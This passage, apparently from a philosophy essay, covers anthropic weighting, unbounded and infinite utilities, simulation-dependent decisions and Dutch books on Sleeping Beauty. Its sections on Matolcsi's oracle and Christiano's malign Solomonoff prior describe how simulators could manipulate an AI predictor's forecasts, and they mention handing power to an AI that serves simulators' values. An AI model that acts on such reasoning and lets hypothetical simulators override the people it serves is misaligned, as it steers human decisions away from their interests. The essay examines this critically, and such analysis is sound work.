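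That is less reassuring for someone who has to compare worlds that all exist. Suppose an agent has copies in worlds A and B. On one computer, A's program is 10 bits long and B's is 13, and on another computer the lengths are reversed. One policy gains 1 unit in A, and another gains 4 units in B. With the first computer, the policies are worth 8/9 and 4/9, so she should help A. With the second, they are worth 1/9 and 32/9, so she should help B. She already knows that both worlds exist, and she can't learn which computer to use by observing more of them.

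Finney quotes a related complaint by Paddy Leahy in *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark* (2005). Leahy objects that people can get any answer they like by picking the right weights. He suspects that the inhabitants of a very complex universe would have written papers defending "natural" weights that favour complexity.

Wei Dai, who says he came up with UDASSA, later gave it up. In 2007 messages that he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he argues that nobody has any idea what would make one universal computer the right one. He also worries about what the distribution leaves out. For example, it gives zero weight to a world with a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever halt, because no program can do this. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, admits that this is a challenge for anyone who isn't certain that oracles are impossible.

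Evidence couldn't correct the mistake, because no observation can raise a hypothesis's weight from zero. If a device answered a million halting questions correctly, someone using the universal distribution would have to conclude that it contained a list of a million answers, or something similar. Dai feared that an AI built on this distribution could never give up the same belief. He tried basing the weights on the length of a world's description in set theory, which covers more of mathematics, but then he had to choose a version of set theory and faced the same problems.

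Dai also argues that decisions don't require weights for observers. Suppose a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, he supports your family. All the copies will give the same answer. For every ten worlds, there are 91 copies of you in the one where the die landed on 0 and one in each of the other nine, so counting copies gives a 91% chance of 0. But Dai would say "no", because your family then gets support in nine worlds out of ten.

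He concludes that only the weights of outcomes an agent cares about matter, and that these weights can express how much she cares about each outcome, in which case they may differ between people.

The example doesn't refute the 91% because, as one commenter on Dai's post points out, the scientist pays the family once per world, not once per copy. If he instead gave a treat to each copy who guessed correctly, "yes" would earn an average of 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 treats and "no" only 0.9. Another commenter doubts that UDASSA gives 91%, because a program needs extra bits to pick out one of the copies. But Dai is right that you can choose your answer without assigning probabilities to where you might be.

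An agent who has settled on her weights gets the same sum whether they are facts or attitudes. The distinction can matter if she hasn't settled on them. If the weights are facts, she can be unsure what they are. In the example with two computers, she might think each equally likely to be the right one. Both worlds would then have an expected share of 1/2, and she should help B (2 units against 0.5). If the weights express how much she cares about each world, there is no hidden fact for her to discover, and someone with different weights isn't making a mistake. The two could gain by trading, with each giving up a little in the world she cares less about.

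A middle position is that choosing weights is like choosing ethical values. No fact determines the right choice, but some choices are much more natural than others. This would explain why so many people are drawn to simplicity even though nobody can say which computer should be used to measure it. A more sceptical view is that there is no coherent way to weight absolutely everything, in which case the expected-utility sum would be undefined.

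### The objection that the total is fixed

Even if everything that can exist already does, what people do can still change total utility. The objection that total utility must be fixed because the total weight in a deterministic multiverse is fixed confuses weight with value. The weights always add up to 1, but the people in each world can be better or worse off. In the donor's case, the worlds have the same weights whichever project she funds, yet the weighted total is five lives for the rescue and four for the clinic.

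The objector may reply that the donor's choice is also determined, so only one of those totals was ever possible. But the same would be true in a single deterministic world. Her deliberation helps determine the total, and to deliberate she has to compare what would follow from each choice. Price makes a similar point about quantum mechanics, where choosing between actions already amounts to choosing between wave functions that each describe all the branches.

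Some worlds probably contain copies of the donor who choose the clinic. Even if there is one for every copy who chooses the rescue, the two needn't have equal weight. If she has good reasons to choose the rescue, a world in which the same reasoning ends in the opposite choice must include an extra event that interferes. If it takes 20 more bits to describe that event, the world has about a millionth of the weight of one without it. If she decided by a quantum coin toss instead, each choice would occur in half of the branches by weight, and the average would be 4.5 lives.

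Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, uses "measure" for the amount of consciousness in a branch and points out that deaths reduce the total. In quantum Russian roulette, a player dies in 90% of the branches and wins a prize in the rest. If staying alive is worth 100 units and the prize adds 20, playing is worth 0.1 × 120 = 12 units and refusing is worth 100. A player who says she is bound to experience winning ignores the 90% of her measure that would be lost.

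The objection is stronger when someone wants to create a world. Tegmark asks whether running a simulation makes its inhabitants exist any more than they already do as part of a mathematical structure. A complete description of their world might fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick's existence should matter to them.

On UDASSA, running the simulation does matter, because it gives programs another way to produce its inhabitants. Suppose the shortest program that produces one of them directly is 40 bits long, and the shortest that goes through our world and its simulation is 60. Running the simulation then raises her weight by about one part in a million. If the direct program is 80 bits long instead, running the simulation multiplies her weight by about a million. It adds 2⁻⁶⁰ to her weight in both cases, so if the two lives are equally good, it adds equally to the weighted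 total.

### Why unbounded utilities have no expected value

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the expected-utility sum might not have a defined value. As in Pascal's mugging, an enormous payoff can have a short description, so it can occur in a world with a fairly short program. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that the sum has no defined value for any unbounded computable utility function. He assumes that the agent gives some weight to every computable hypothesis that fits her observations, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each weight. The universal distribution meets these conditions.

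The proof starts by numbering all the programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B grows so fast that, for any function f that a program can calculate, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many values of n.

De Blanc then turns each record-breaking program into a hypothesis about the world. Under this hypothesis, everything the agent has observed so far is accurate, and her next action leads to an outcome whose utility has a size of at least B(n). The hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/q(n), where q(n) can be computed by a program. Since B(n) is at least as large as q(n) infinitely often, the weight multiplied by the size of the utility is at least 1 infinitely often. An infinite sum can converge to a finite number only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the sum for the action's expected utility doesn't converge.

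*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. If her utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If her utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem agree with everything she has seen.

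The same construction also makes the sum fail when an agent compares two actions by only the differences between their payoffs. Anything the actions share cancels, but some hypotheses give a huge payoff to one action and none to the other. The problem also affects someone who thinks that all the worlds exist and takes the square root of their combined value, because she first needs a finite total.

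The simplest remedy de Blanc suggests is a bounded utility function. If every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, the weighted average must also lie in that range. The drawback is that making a large benefit much larger adds little utility. Suppose the utility of saving v lives is v/(v + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 9,000 lives for certain has a utility of 0.9. A 90% chance of saving any larger number, even a googolplex, has an expected utility below 0.9, so the agent should always choose to save the 9,000.

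Discounting the future also keeps a world's total value finite if there is a limit to how much value each year can contain. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a world that produces one unit every year forever is worth 100 units in total. But someone who lives a thousand years from now counts for only about 1/23,000 as much as someone alive today. A milder version weights each starting date by how simple it is to describe, and discounts from that date onwards. This gives distant people more weight, but they count for more if they happen to live just after an easily described date, such as the year one trillion.

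De Blanc also suggests leaving out some computable worlds, which is hard to justify if the universal distribution was chosen because it includes them all. A leverage penalty like Hanson's keeps every world but reduces its weight in proportion to the payoff it offers. The theorem then doesn't apply, because no program can calculate a minimum weight for every hypothesis when the payoffs can outgrow any computable function. But Yudkowsky found that the penalty can make some truths almost impossible to learn.

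Another way to avoid the problem is a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc's example is an agent who values each stream of observations by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Her expected utility is finite even though her utility has no limit, but few people care about anything like that. He adds that his 2009 theorem assumes an agent who cares only about her own perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing her family but not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't directly cover agents who care about the world, and whether their expected utility is finite depends on the details of their utility functions.

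### Worlds with infinitely many people

A short program can produce a world that goes on forever and contains infinitely many happy people. That world's weight is above zero, so its weighted value is infinite, and the five lives the donor saves no longer change the total. If there are also infinitely many miserable people, the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. Bostrom calls this threat to ethics "infinitarian paralysis", because anyone who judged actions by their effect on the total would have to be indifferent between them all.

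Counting people more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every tenth person on one endless road is ill, while only every tenth person on another is healthy. The first road seems much better, but both have infinitely many healthy people and infinitely many ill ones. We could make the first road look exactly like the second by moving people along it, without anyone falling ill. So if the first road is better, we can make things worse just by changing where people stand.

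Carlsmith argues that such problems undermine the hope for a simple utilitarianism whose followers accept whatever conclusion follows from the sum, however strange. In some cases no conclusion follows, because the theory breaks down. Infinities also weaken the case for prioritizing humanity's long-term future. That case usually rests on the enormous but finite number of people who might live, and even a small chance of an infinite benefit would outweigh them all.

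UDASSA gives every observer-moment a weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1. The total is therefore finite as long as there is a limit to how good or bad a single moment can be. The donor's five people then make a difference to the total again, because each of them has positive weight.

But the size of the difference depends on how easy those people are to locate. Suppose a donor can either add one unit of wellbeing for each of 500 people in ordinary places or build a monument next to one person who already has one unit. If the monument lets a program ten bits shorter locate that person, her weight rises by a factor of 1,024. Counting each unit at an ordinary person's weight, the monument adds 1,023 and the help adds 500, so under these weights the donor should build the monument. (Simulators could likewise give their simulations more weight by placing them where short programs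 would find them.) Most people would see the monument result as a reason to reject the weights, but any other weights that keep the total finite must also count some people for less than others, because infinitely many equal positive weights add up to infinity.

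## The view that simulators may respond to what we choose

The simulators Tomasik describes run short copies of planets like ours and ignore what anyone inside them chooses. Other writers suppose that simulators may be watching and may act on what we do. The expected utility of each option then has to include their response, which can change how the options rank if it differs between them.

### A predictor who simulates you

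The simplest case is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who simulates the participant to forecast her choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor who sorted people into categories could be right often enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, but that only a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts could be right 99.99% of the time. This is because someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal also assumes that consciousness depends on what a brain does and not on what it is made of. If so, the simulation is conscious, and the participant can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person.

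Suppose she gives probability p to being the simulation, and wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible. Taking one box costs her $1,000 if she is real and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if she is the simulation. For a causal theorist, its advantage is therefore

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

This is positive if p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the sum because a causal theorist counts only what her choice causes. An evidential theorist also counts what the choice indicates about the other copy. At even odds and with a near-perfect predictor, the advantage under EDT is therefore about $999,000, twice as large as under CDT.

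This result depends on the simulated person caring about money that goes to someone else. She will never spend it, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If she wants money only for herself, the first term of the sum is zero. Taking one box is then worse by (1 − p) × $1,000, so a selfish causal theorist takes both boxes even if she is 99% sure that she is the simulation. Even a little concern for the real participant can change this. At even odds, she should take one box if, supposing she is the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real participant at more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

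Neal finds complete indifference to the real participant bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her future. This argument seems to overlook a difference, since people expect to become their future selves, and the simulation will never become the real participant. But few people would care less than a thousandth as much about someone who shares all their memories as about themselves.

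The problem becomes more complicated if the predictor runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority chooses. One simulation's choice then matters only if the other two disagree. If the other copies were certain to take one box, a copy could safely take both, since she would gain $1,000 if she were real and change nothing if she weren't. Neal calculates that the best policy is to take both boxes at random about one time in 6,000, which earns the real participant an average of eight cents more than always taking one. Causal theorists can also end up with a much worse policy. If each copy expects the others to take both boxes, she can't change the majority, so she takes both too, and the real participant gets only $1,000.

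Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal theorist could treat every problem of this kind as if the other party were simulating her, even when it isn't. They prove that if the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with her probability of choosing each action, she can assign herself probabilities under which CDT permits the policy that is best ex ante. If the behaviour jumps, in some cases no reasonable assignment always works. Neal would not extend the idea to a predictor who only sorts people into categories. In Neal's view, nobody facing such a predictor needs to wonder whether she is a simulation, and she should take both boxes.

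Neal sets aside the worry that the whole situation might be simulated, with no real participant and no money, though he thinks it would be a major concern in practice. Someone who thinks our world might be a simulation is in a similar position. She has to guess whether anyone is watching, what they want and how they would respond.

### Being worth keeping

Hanson's advice to live more for today requires only that simulations tend to end early. He also draws on the kinds of simulation that people make now to suggest how to keep a simulation going. If simulators want entertainment, he says, you should be funny, outrageous, violent or heroic. If they play famous people in their simulations and leave when bored, you should keep the famous people around you interested. If they like turning points in history, you should take part in them and try to stop them from ending. If they enjoy rewarding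 virtue, you should live a life they would praise.

These recommendations can conflict, since a violent life may be entertaining but is unlikely to be praiseworthy. Hanson accepts that a decision should rest on a weighted average over all the worlds you might be in, so his advice applies only if the possible simulations favor the same behavior on average. The recommendations also depend heavily on the simulation's purpose. For example, in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) imagines one meant to develop humanity and infers that an AI inside it should protect people. Hanson also told Horgan in an interview, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts he is in a simulation. People today spend very little time simulating ordinary farmers or foragers, and he doubts that future people will be much more interested in us.

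### The risk of being switched off

Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* gives a more specific reason to expect a response. Suppose future researchers simulate their ancestors many times to learn how history might have gone differently. If the simulated people ran simulations of their own, they could overload the original computer, and programmers usually stop a program that does this. The researchers could instead alter the simulated people so that they never want to build such computers, but they would then learn less about real history. A civilisation that is about to simulate its ancestors should therefore worry that someone will switch off its own world. Ending each simulation before its inhabitants can build their own would not remove this worry, because the civilisation's own simulators may do the same.

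Greene illustrates the decision with the example of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that would run millions of simulations of her past. The program terminates any simulated Margaret who chooses to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

An evidential theorist treats her choice as evidence of what the original Margaret chose. If she runs the program, the original probably did too, in which case there are millions of simulated Margarets and she is almost certainly one of them. Running it is therefore worth nearly −1, so she should refuse. A causal theorist should run the program if her probability of being simulated is below 1/2, but this probability depends on what she expects to do. It rises as she becomes more confident that she will run the program, and running it seems safer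 as she becomes more confident that she will refuse. Some causal theorists conclude that CDT gives her no stable advice.

The harm of termination is probably much greater than the benefit of the simulations, which strengthens the case for refusing. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, a causal theorist should run the program only if the chance of termination is below 1/1,001, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Even if Margaret is 99% sure that the original refused, the remaining 1% is about ten times that threshold. Greene adds that if she refuses for reasons the original would share, she can infer that the original refused too, and that she is probably not in one of these simulations.

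Greene also worries about experiments that test whether we are simulated. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington suggested that a simulation might leave traces in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares looking for these traces to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. We would learn little from a "boring" result, because a good simulation would show no traces. A "shocking" result would prove that we are simulated, but it might also ruin the simulation as a model of history and lead the simulators to end it.

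Let s be the chance of the shocking result, K the value of the knowledge it would give us, t the chance that it leads to termination, and L the loss if it does. If the boring result is worth nothing, the expected value of the experiment is

s × (K − t × L)

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on s. If termination is 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge is good, the experiment is worthwhile only if t is below 0.1%, even for someone who thinks we are almost certainly not simulated. But s does matter if the boring result has some value. If s is one in a million and t is 10%, the expected loss is about 0.0001 × K, which the ordinary scientific value of cosmic-ray data could easily outweigh. If L is instead a billion times K, the expected loss is about 100 × K.

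Greene thinks we should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He points out that physicists would not have accepted even a 0.001% chance of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider without extreme benefits. But nobody can estimate t. Simulators who suspect that they too are simulated might want to see how a society reacts to discovering that it is in a simulation, and might switch off worlds that never discover this. The discovery might also change history very little, since many people already believe that someone created the world, and they still go to work and fight wars.

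Greene denies that the argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, since it uses finite utilities and a specific hypothesis based on how people use computers today. This reply is fair, but it means the argument is only as strong as our guesses about how simulators would behave.

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, looks for principles that almost any civilisation would recognise. Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't communicate will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. In the same way, Critch imagines asking members of every civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, with each trying to give the most common answer. A civilisation needs stable expectations about who controls what, and it is hard to imagine one that thrives while treating theft as good. This argument is short enough for most civilisations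 to find, so they would expect one another to answer "bad", and even a civilisation of thieves could work out that this was the common answer.

Critch argues that if we respect such principles, others are more likely to see us as good partners and less likely to see us as a threat to contain. In replies to readers, Critch lists a lower risk of simulation shutdown among the benefits. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom similarly suggests that our civilisation probably exists within a "cosmic host" of more powerful beings, possibly including simulators, and that humility towards them may be appropriate. The LessWrong post *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that this view relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced minds want and whether they think alike.

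Simulators could also recognise a principle without following it or rewarding it in others. But we lose little by following Critch's advice if nobody is watching, because we already have good reasons to be honest and not to steal.

### An oracle that simulators can sway

Simulators might also influence worlds that they didn't create. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions. Neighbouring aliens demand some of our territory. We ask the oracle how likely it is that, ten years from now, our president will approve of the decision if we go to war, and how likely if we give in. By any normal calculation, we would win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust.

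The oracle, however, reasons that it is probably in a simulation. Simulating a lone oracle with an important question takes little computation, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. Someone might run these simulations to influence the real oracles. The oracle also calculates that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than ours, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. Such simulators would show a simulated oracle a satisfied president if it advised giving in and a dissatisfied president if it advised war. An oracle that can't tell whether it is real should therefore predict that giving in will lead to approval. The real oracle makes this prediction, and humanity gives in.

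Suppose there are 999 simulated oracles for each real one. In reality, the president would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 20% probability. In the simulations, the president always approves of giving in and never of war. Suppose also that a good outcome is worth a billion units in reality and one unit in a simulation.

| | War | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 0.09% | 99.92% |
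| Expected value in units | 900,000 | 200,001 |

Giving in will almost certainly produce approval, but war has a much higher expected value because nearly everything of value is at stake in the real world. If there are N simulations for each real oracle and the simulators add g units of value as a reward in each, giving in has the higher expected value only if N × g exceeds 700 million. Running more simulations without increasing the total reward doesn't help the simulators. They would have to provide more value than the real world loses by giving in, and then giving in would be a reasonable trade.

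Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are "cursed", because anyone who can run enough simulations can manipulate them, and that we should rely on expected values instead. He thinks simulators would be especially interested in people who are thinking about simulations, so he thought he was probably in a short simulation while writing about them. He saw a decent chance that a message would soon appear in the sky thanking him for his work. But he would not have bet $100 on it, because if he won, his world would be about to end and the money would be worthless. He recommends acting mostly as if we were not in a simulation.

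Expected values depend on probabilities, so using them still requires estimating how many simulations there are. They protect against manipulation only if most of the value at stake lies outside the simulations. Tomasik's calculation shows that the value of helping people in short simulations can add up if there are enough of them. Selfish people have less protection, for the same reason that a selfish participant in Newcomb's problem ignores the real participant's million. If 999 of your 1,000 copies will get a small reward for giving in, and you care only about the copy you happen to be, you should probably give in. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish people and suggests that they reconsider what they mean by selfishness.

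### The universal distribution as a special case

Matolcsi's story is a simpler version of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the universal distribution, which gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of making predictions from this distribution. The predictor takes every program that reproduces its observations so far and averages what they output next, using those weights.

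Christiano argued that these predictions could be "malign". Some short programs probably produce universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might want to influence other universes, and could do so by simulating the observations of predictors whose forecasts affect important decisions. The simulated observations would match the real ones until a crucial moment, so the program that produced the simulators' universe would keep its weight. The simulators would then change the simulated observations.

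In the oracle story, the simulated oracles outweigh the real one because there are so many of them. In Christiano's version, a single simulation can outweigh the real predictor if it takes fewer bits to specify. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose it takes 200 bits to describe our universe and another 100 to locate the predictor in it. If the simulators' universe takes 170 bits and locating their simulation takes 110, the total is 280 bits instead of 300, and the simulation has about a million times the weight of the real predictor. If the simulation's total were 310 bits instead, it would have only about a thousandth of the predictor's weight.

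*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which the simulators don't need a simpler universe. Their universe has the same laws of physics as the one they simulate but different starting conditions. They run a trillion simulations, each about as easy to specify as the original, so together the simulations have about a trillion times the original's weight. The simulators can also end each simulation after interfering with it and start another from an untouched copy. The predictor therefore can't conclude from the lack of strange events so far that it is safe.

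The total error of Solomonoff induction is limited because programs lose weight when they make bad predictions. Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* debate how much protection this provides. Simulators could wait for a decision that matters enough to justify the lost weight. They could also mislead a predictor about options that nobody will choose. For example, if the predictor wrongly forecasts that a war would end badly, humanity will give in and never find out that the forecast was wrong.

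A more basic objection is that nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because calculating the weights exactly would require knowing which programs eventually halt. Simulators in a computable universe therefore couldn't calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would forecast, and might struggle to coordinate with simulators in other universes. Any predictor we built would have to use an approximation, and Christiano's argument may not apply to it. For example, we could ignore programs that are too long or too slow. This might exclude universes in which simulators need billions of years to evolve, but one commenter points out that it would probably exclude our own universe too.

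The former critic used to think that if the universal distribution gives simulators a lot of weight, we should too, so there is no attack to worry about. The critic's mind changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't use our knowledge that every predictor is part of the world and runs on some physical system. Under Solomonoff induction, the data could have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes extra bits to specify that the data comes from a robot or a brain on an inhabited planet. The hypothesis that simulators are responsible needs fewer of these extra bits, because simulators are interested only in decision-makers. The post compares this reasoning to arguing, "I think, therefore God exists." The universal distribution may therefore give simulators more weight than we should.

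The author still guesses that the universal distribution is not malign in practice. The argument that it is malign probably fails if any one of several conditions is not met. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care very much about influencing other universes, and our universe would have to be computable.

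### Do opposite wishes cancel?

A common objection to all these arguments is that we have no idea what simulators want. For every simulator who would reward an action, there may be another who would punish it or reward the opposite. If they are equally likely, their effects cancel.

In the donor's case, the rescue is worth 5 units and the clinic 4. Suppose a simulator will add 10 units to the world with probability a if she funds the clinic, and with probability b if she funds the rescue. The clinic is then worth 4 + 10a and the rescue 5 + 10b, so she should switch to the clinic only if a exceeds b by more than ten percentage points. If a and b are equal, the rescue stays ahead by 1 unit, whether both are 1% or 40%. The objection can therefore succeed even if we are quite likely to be in a simulation whose creators respond to us.

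Matolcsi replies that all possible simulators, whatever they value, would like us to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators value and serves those values, so they are more likely to reward us for doing this than for refusing. Wei Dai likewise thinks a civilisation in this position would have strong reasons to work out which way simulators' influences point on average, and should not assume that they cancel out.

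Others doubt that we could work out what simulators want. Computing power is useful for almost any goal, so running simulations reveals very little about a simulator's goals. Even the interest that simulators are supposed to share is questionable. Historians who simulate us to learn how an undisturbed civilisation behaves would prefer us to ignore them. Simulators with unusual values might expect little from an AI that mostly serves everyone else. Our own descendants might simulate us and reward us for staying loyal to human values.

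These wishes probably don't cancel exactly, but a small imbalance matters only if the action requires little sacrifice or the stakes are high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that we are in a simulation whose creators respond to an action, and that they are two percentage points more likely to reward it than to punish it. If the reward or punishment is a million units, the action gains 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200 units on average. That could justify a little extra honesty, but not handing over power, which could destroy our whole future if we are not in a simulation. We also need to know whether simulators are more likely to reward or punish an action, and we have little evidence about that outside a few cases like Critch's.

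With large enough stakes, even a tiny imbalance would decide the choice, so anyone who reasons this way can be exploited. As in Pascal's mugging, a stranger could keep claiming higher stakes until the person gave in. Someone who always gave in would soon lose everything. This is a good reason not to be that kind of agent, but it isn't evidence that the simulators don't exist.

An updateless agent has a better defence. In the oracle story, the simulators run their simulations only because they expect to sway real oracles, so they would have no reason to run them if they could predict that real oracles would ignore them. With the earlier numbers, a policy of ignoring simulators is worth 900 million units to the real world and a policy of giving in is worth 200 million, so an updateless agent would ignore them.

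One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests a similar defence against a malign prior. Another replies that an agent needs beliefs about the world before she can choose a policy, and that manipulated beliefs feel the same as any others. If the simulators have already influenced her prior, she may calculate that giving in is the best policy and never suspect manipulation.

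## Do updating and correlation count the same evidence twice?

An evidential theorist who follows SIA gives worlds with many copies of her extra weight in two ways. She thinks such worlds are more probable, and she counts more gains and losses in them because she expects her copies to choose as she does. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they can lead her to accept bets she would have refused beforehand, including sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Critics say she has used one fact twice, as the deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem seem to. Some think she should stop updating and others think she should stop counting her copies' choices, but DiGiovanni thinks she can keep doing both.

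### A bet on a calculator's answer

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example devised by Paul Christiano. You think a mathematical statement X is as likely to be true as false. You check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and it displays "true". Someone then offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You are now 99% confident in X, so the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, and you should refuse.

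Now suppose that N copies of you, scattered across a very large universe, check the same statement on calculators of their own. Everyone whose calculator displays "true" gets the offer and chooses as you do, and you care about the total they all win. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and together win $0.99N. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and together lose $10N. An evidential theorist could weight these totals by her updated probabilities or by her original ones:

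Updated: 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.88N

Original: 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.5N

If she updates, she accepts the bet. The display is 99 times as likely if X is true, so updating moves her from even odds to 99 to 1. But 99 times as many copies also bet if X is true, so she counts the same factor again. Multiplying the two gives 9,801 to 1, and she bets as if she were 99.99% sure. She would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, when 99% confidence justifies risking only $99.

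Christiano thinks 99% is clearly the right answer and that updating causes the error. On his view, an evidential theorist should calculate expected utility with her original probabilities, because the number of copies already accounts for the evidence that updating would normally add. The payoffs support his view. For each pair of one true and one false statement that the copies check, they win $0.99N and lose $10N in total, and they could have worked this out before switching on their calculators.

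But refusing to update leads to strange beliefs. Suppose she follows SSA with the minimal reference class, which only rules out worlds where nobody has her evidence. If she is the only person checking, the display raises her confidence in X to the usual 99%. With ten copies it rises to only 91%, and with a hundred to 61%. With a thousand it stays at almost exactly 50%, despite the calculator's reliability, because someone would almost certainly see "true" even if X were false. She still bets sensibly, at odds of 99 to 1 in every case, because the copies' winnings make up for any lost confidence.

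She could also keep her updated beliefs and count more people. Suppose the copies who see "false" get a matching bet that X is false, and she expects them to accept if she does. Then 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose whether or not X is true, for a total loss of $9.01N. Her confidence in X no longer matters, and she refuses. This works only if her choice is evidence about the choices of people who have seen something different.

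### Two bets on Sleeping Beauty

The calculator bet loses money on average, but the philosopher Rachael Briggs found two bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem that together lose money whatever happens. Such a pair is called a diachronic Dutch book. The experimenters offer Beauty the first bet on Sunday and the second each time she wakes. A small amount ε makes each bet slightly better than fair for the person Briggs has in mind.

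| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | −20 + ε | 5 + ε |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

The Sunday bet is worth 1.5ε at even odds, so Beauty takes it whatever her views. Her views matter when she wakes:

EDT with SIA: ⅓ × (−20 + ε) + ⅔ × 2 × (5 + ε) = 1.67ε

CDT with SIA: ⅓ × (−20 + ε) + ⅔ × (5 + ε) = −3.33 + ε

EDT without updating: ½ × (−20 + ε) + ½ × 2 × (5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε

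Only the evidential thirder accepts the second bet, and she ends the experiment about 5 poorer whether the coin lands heads or tails. She counts the second awakening twice, once in her probability of ⅔ for tails and again when she multiplies the tails payoff by 2.

An earlier Dutch book by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock guarantees a loss for halfers who use causal decision theory. In the Sunday bet, Beauty loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. At each awakening, she wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails (plus a small amount, ε, to make her accept). A causal halfer considers each bet roughly fair when it is offered, but if she takes them all, she loses about 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The next table compares the four combinations, leaving out ε. "Without updating" here means a credence of 1/2 in heads.

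| Beauty's views | Weight of tails against heads | Briggs's second bet | Hitchcock's second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2 to 1 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| EDT without updating | 2 to 1 | −5 | −5 |
| EDT with SIA | 4 to 1 | 0, accepts | −10 |
| CDT without updating | 1 to 1 | −7.5 | 0, accepts |

Judged from Sunday, tails should get twice the weight of heads, because the coin is fair and Sleeping Beauty will bet twice if it lands tails. The evidential thirder applies this factor of two twice, and the causal halfer never applies it.

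A Dutch book is a fair test only if Beauty knows the whole betting scheme and the bookmaker uses no information that she lacks. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) gives an unfair example from Hitchcock that seems to work against causal thirders. A bet on Sunday wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. A second bet, which the bookmaker offers only on Monday, loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. But if Beauty knows the scheme, she can infer from the second offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2, and she refuses the bet.

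SSA doesn't always protect an evidential theorist from Dutch books either. DiGiovanni cites a similar Dutch book by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer against people who include all observer-moments in the reference class. In Dorr's version of the problem, for example, Beauty always wakes on both days, and a bell rings only on Tuesday after heads. When she hears no bell, SSA with this wider class also gives heads 1/3, so a bookmaker can Dutch-book her by offering Briggs's second bet only when there is no bell. With the minimal reference class, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 and she refuses the bet.

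### Why two opposite pairs of views agree

The agreement between the first two rows of the table isn't an accident. Let P(W) be the original probability of a world W, N the number of awakenings in W with Beauty's present evidence, and X the payoff each time she takes the bet there. A causal thirder multiplies the probability by N, and an evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by N. Both accept the bet when

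Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

SIA also rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, but this can't make a positive sum negative. Briggs proved that both pairs of views are safe from Dutch books if Beauty has the same evidence at every awakening. It is also why Armstrong could derive his ticket prices without settling her credence.

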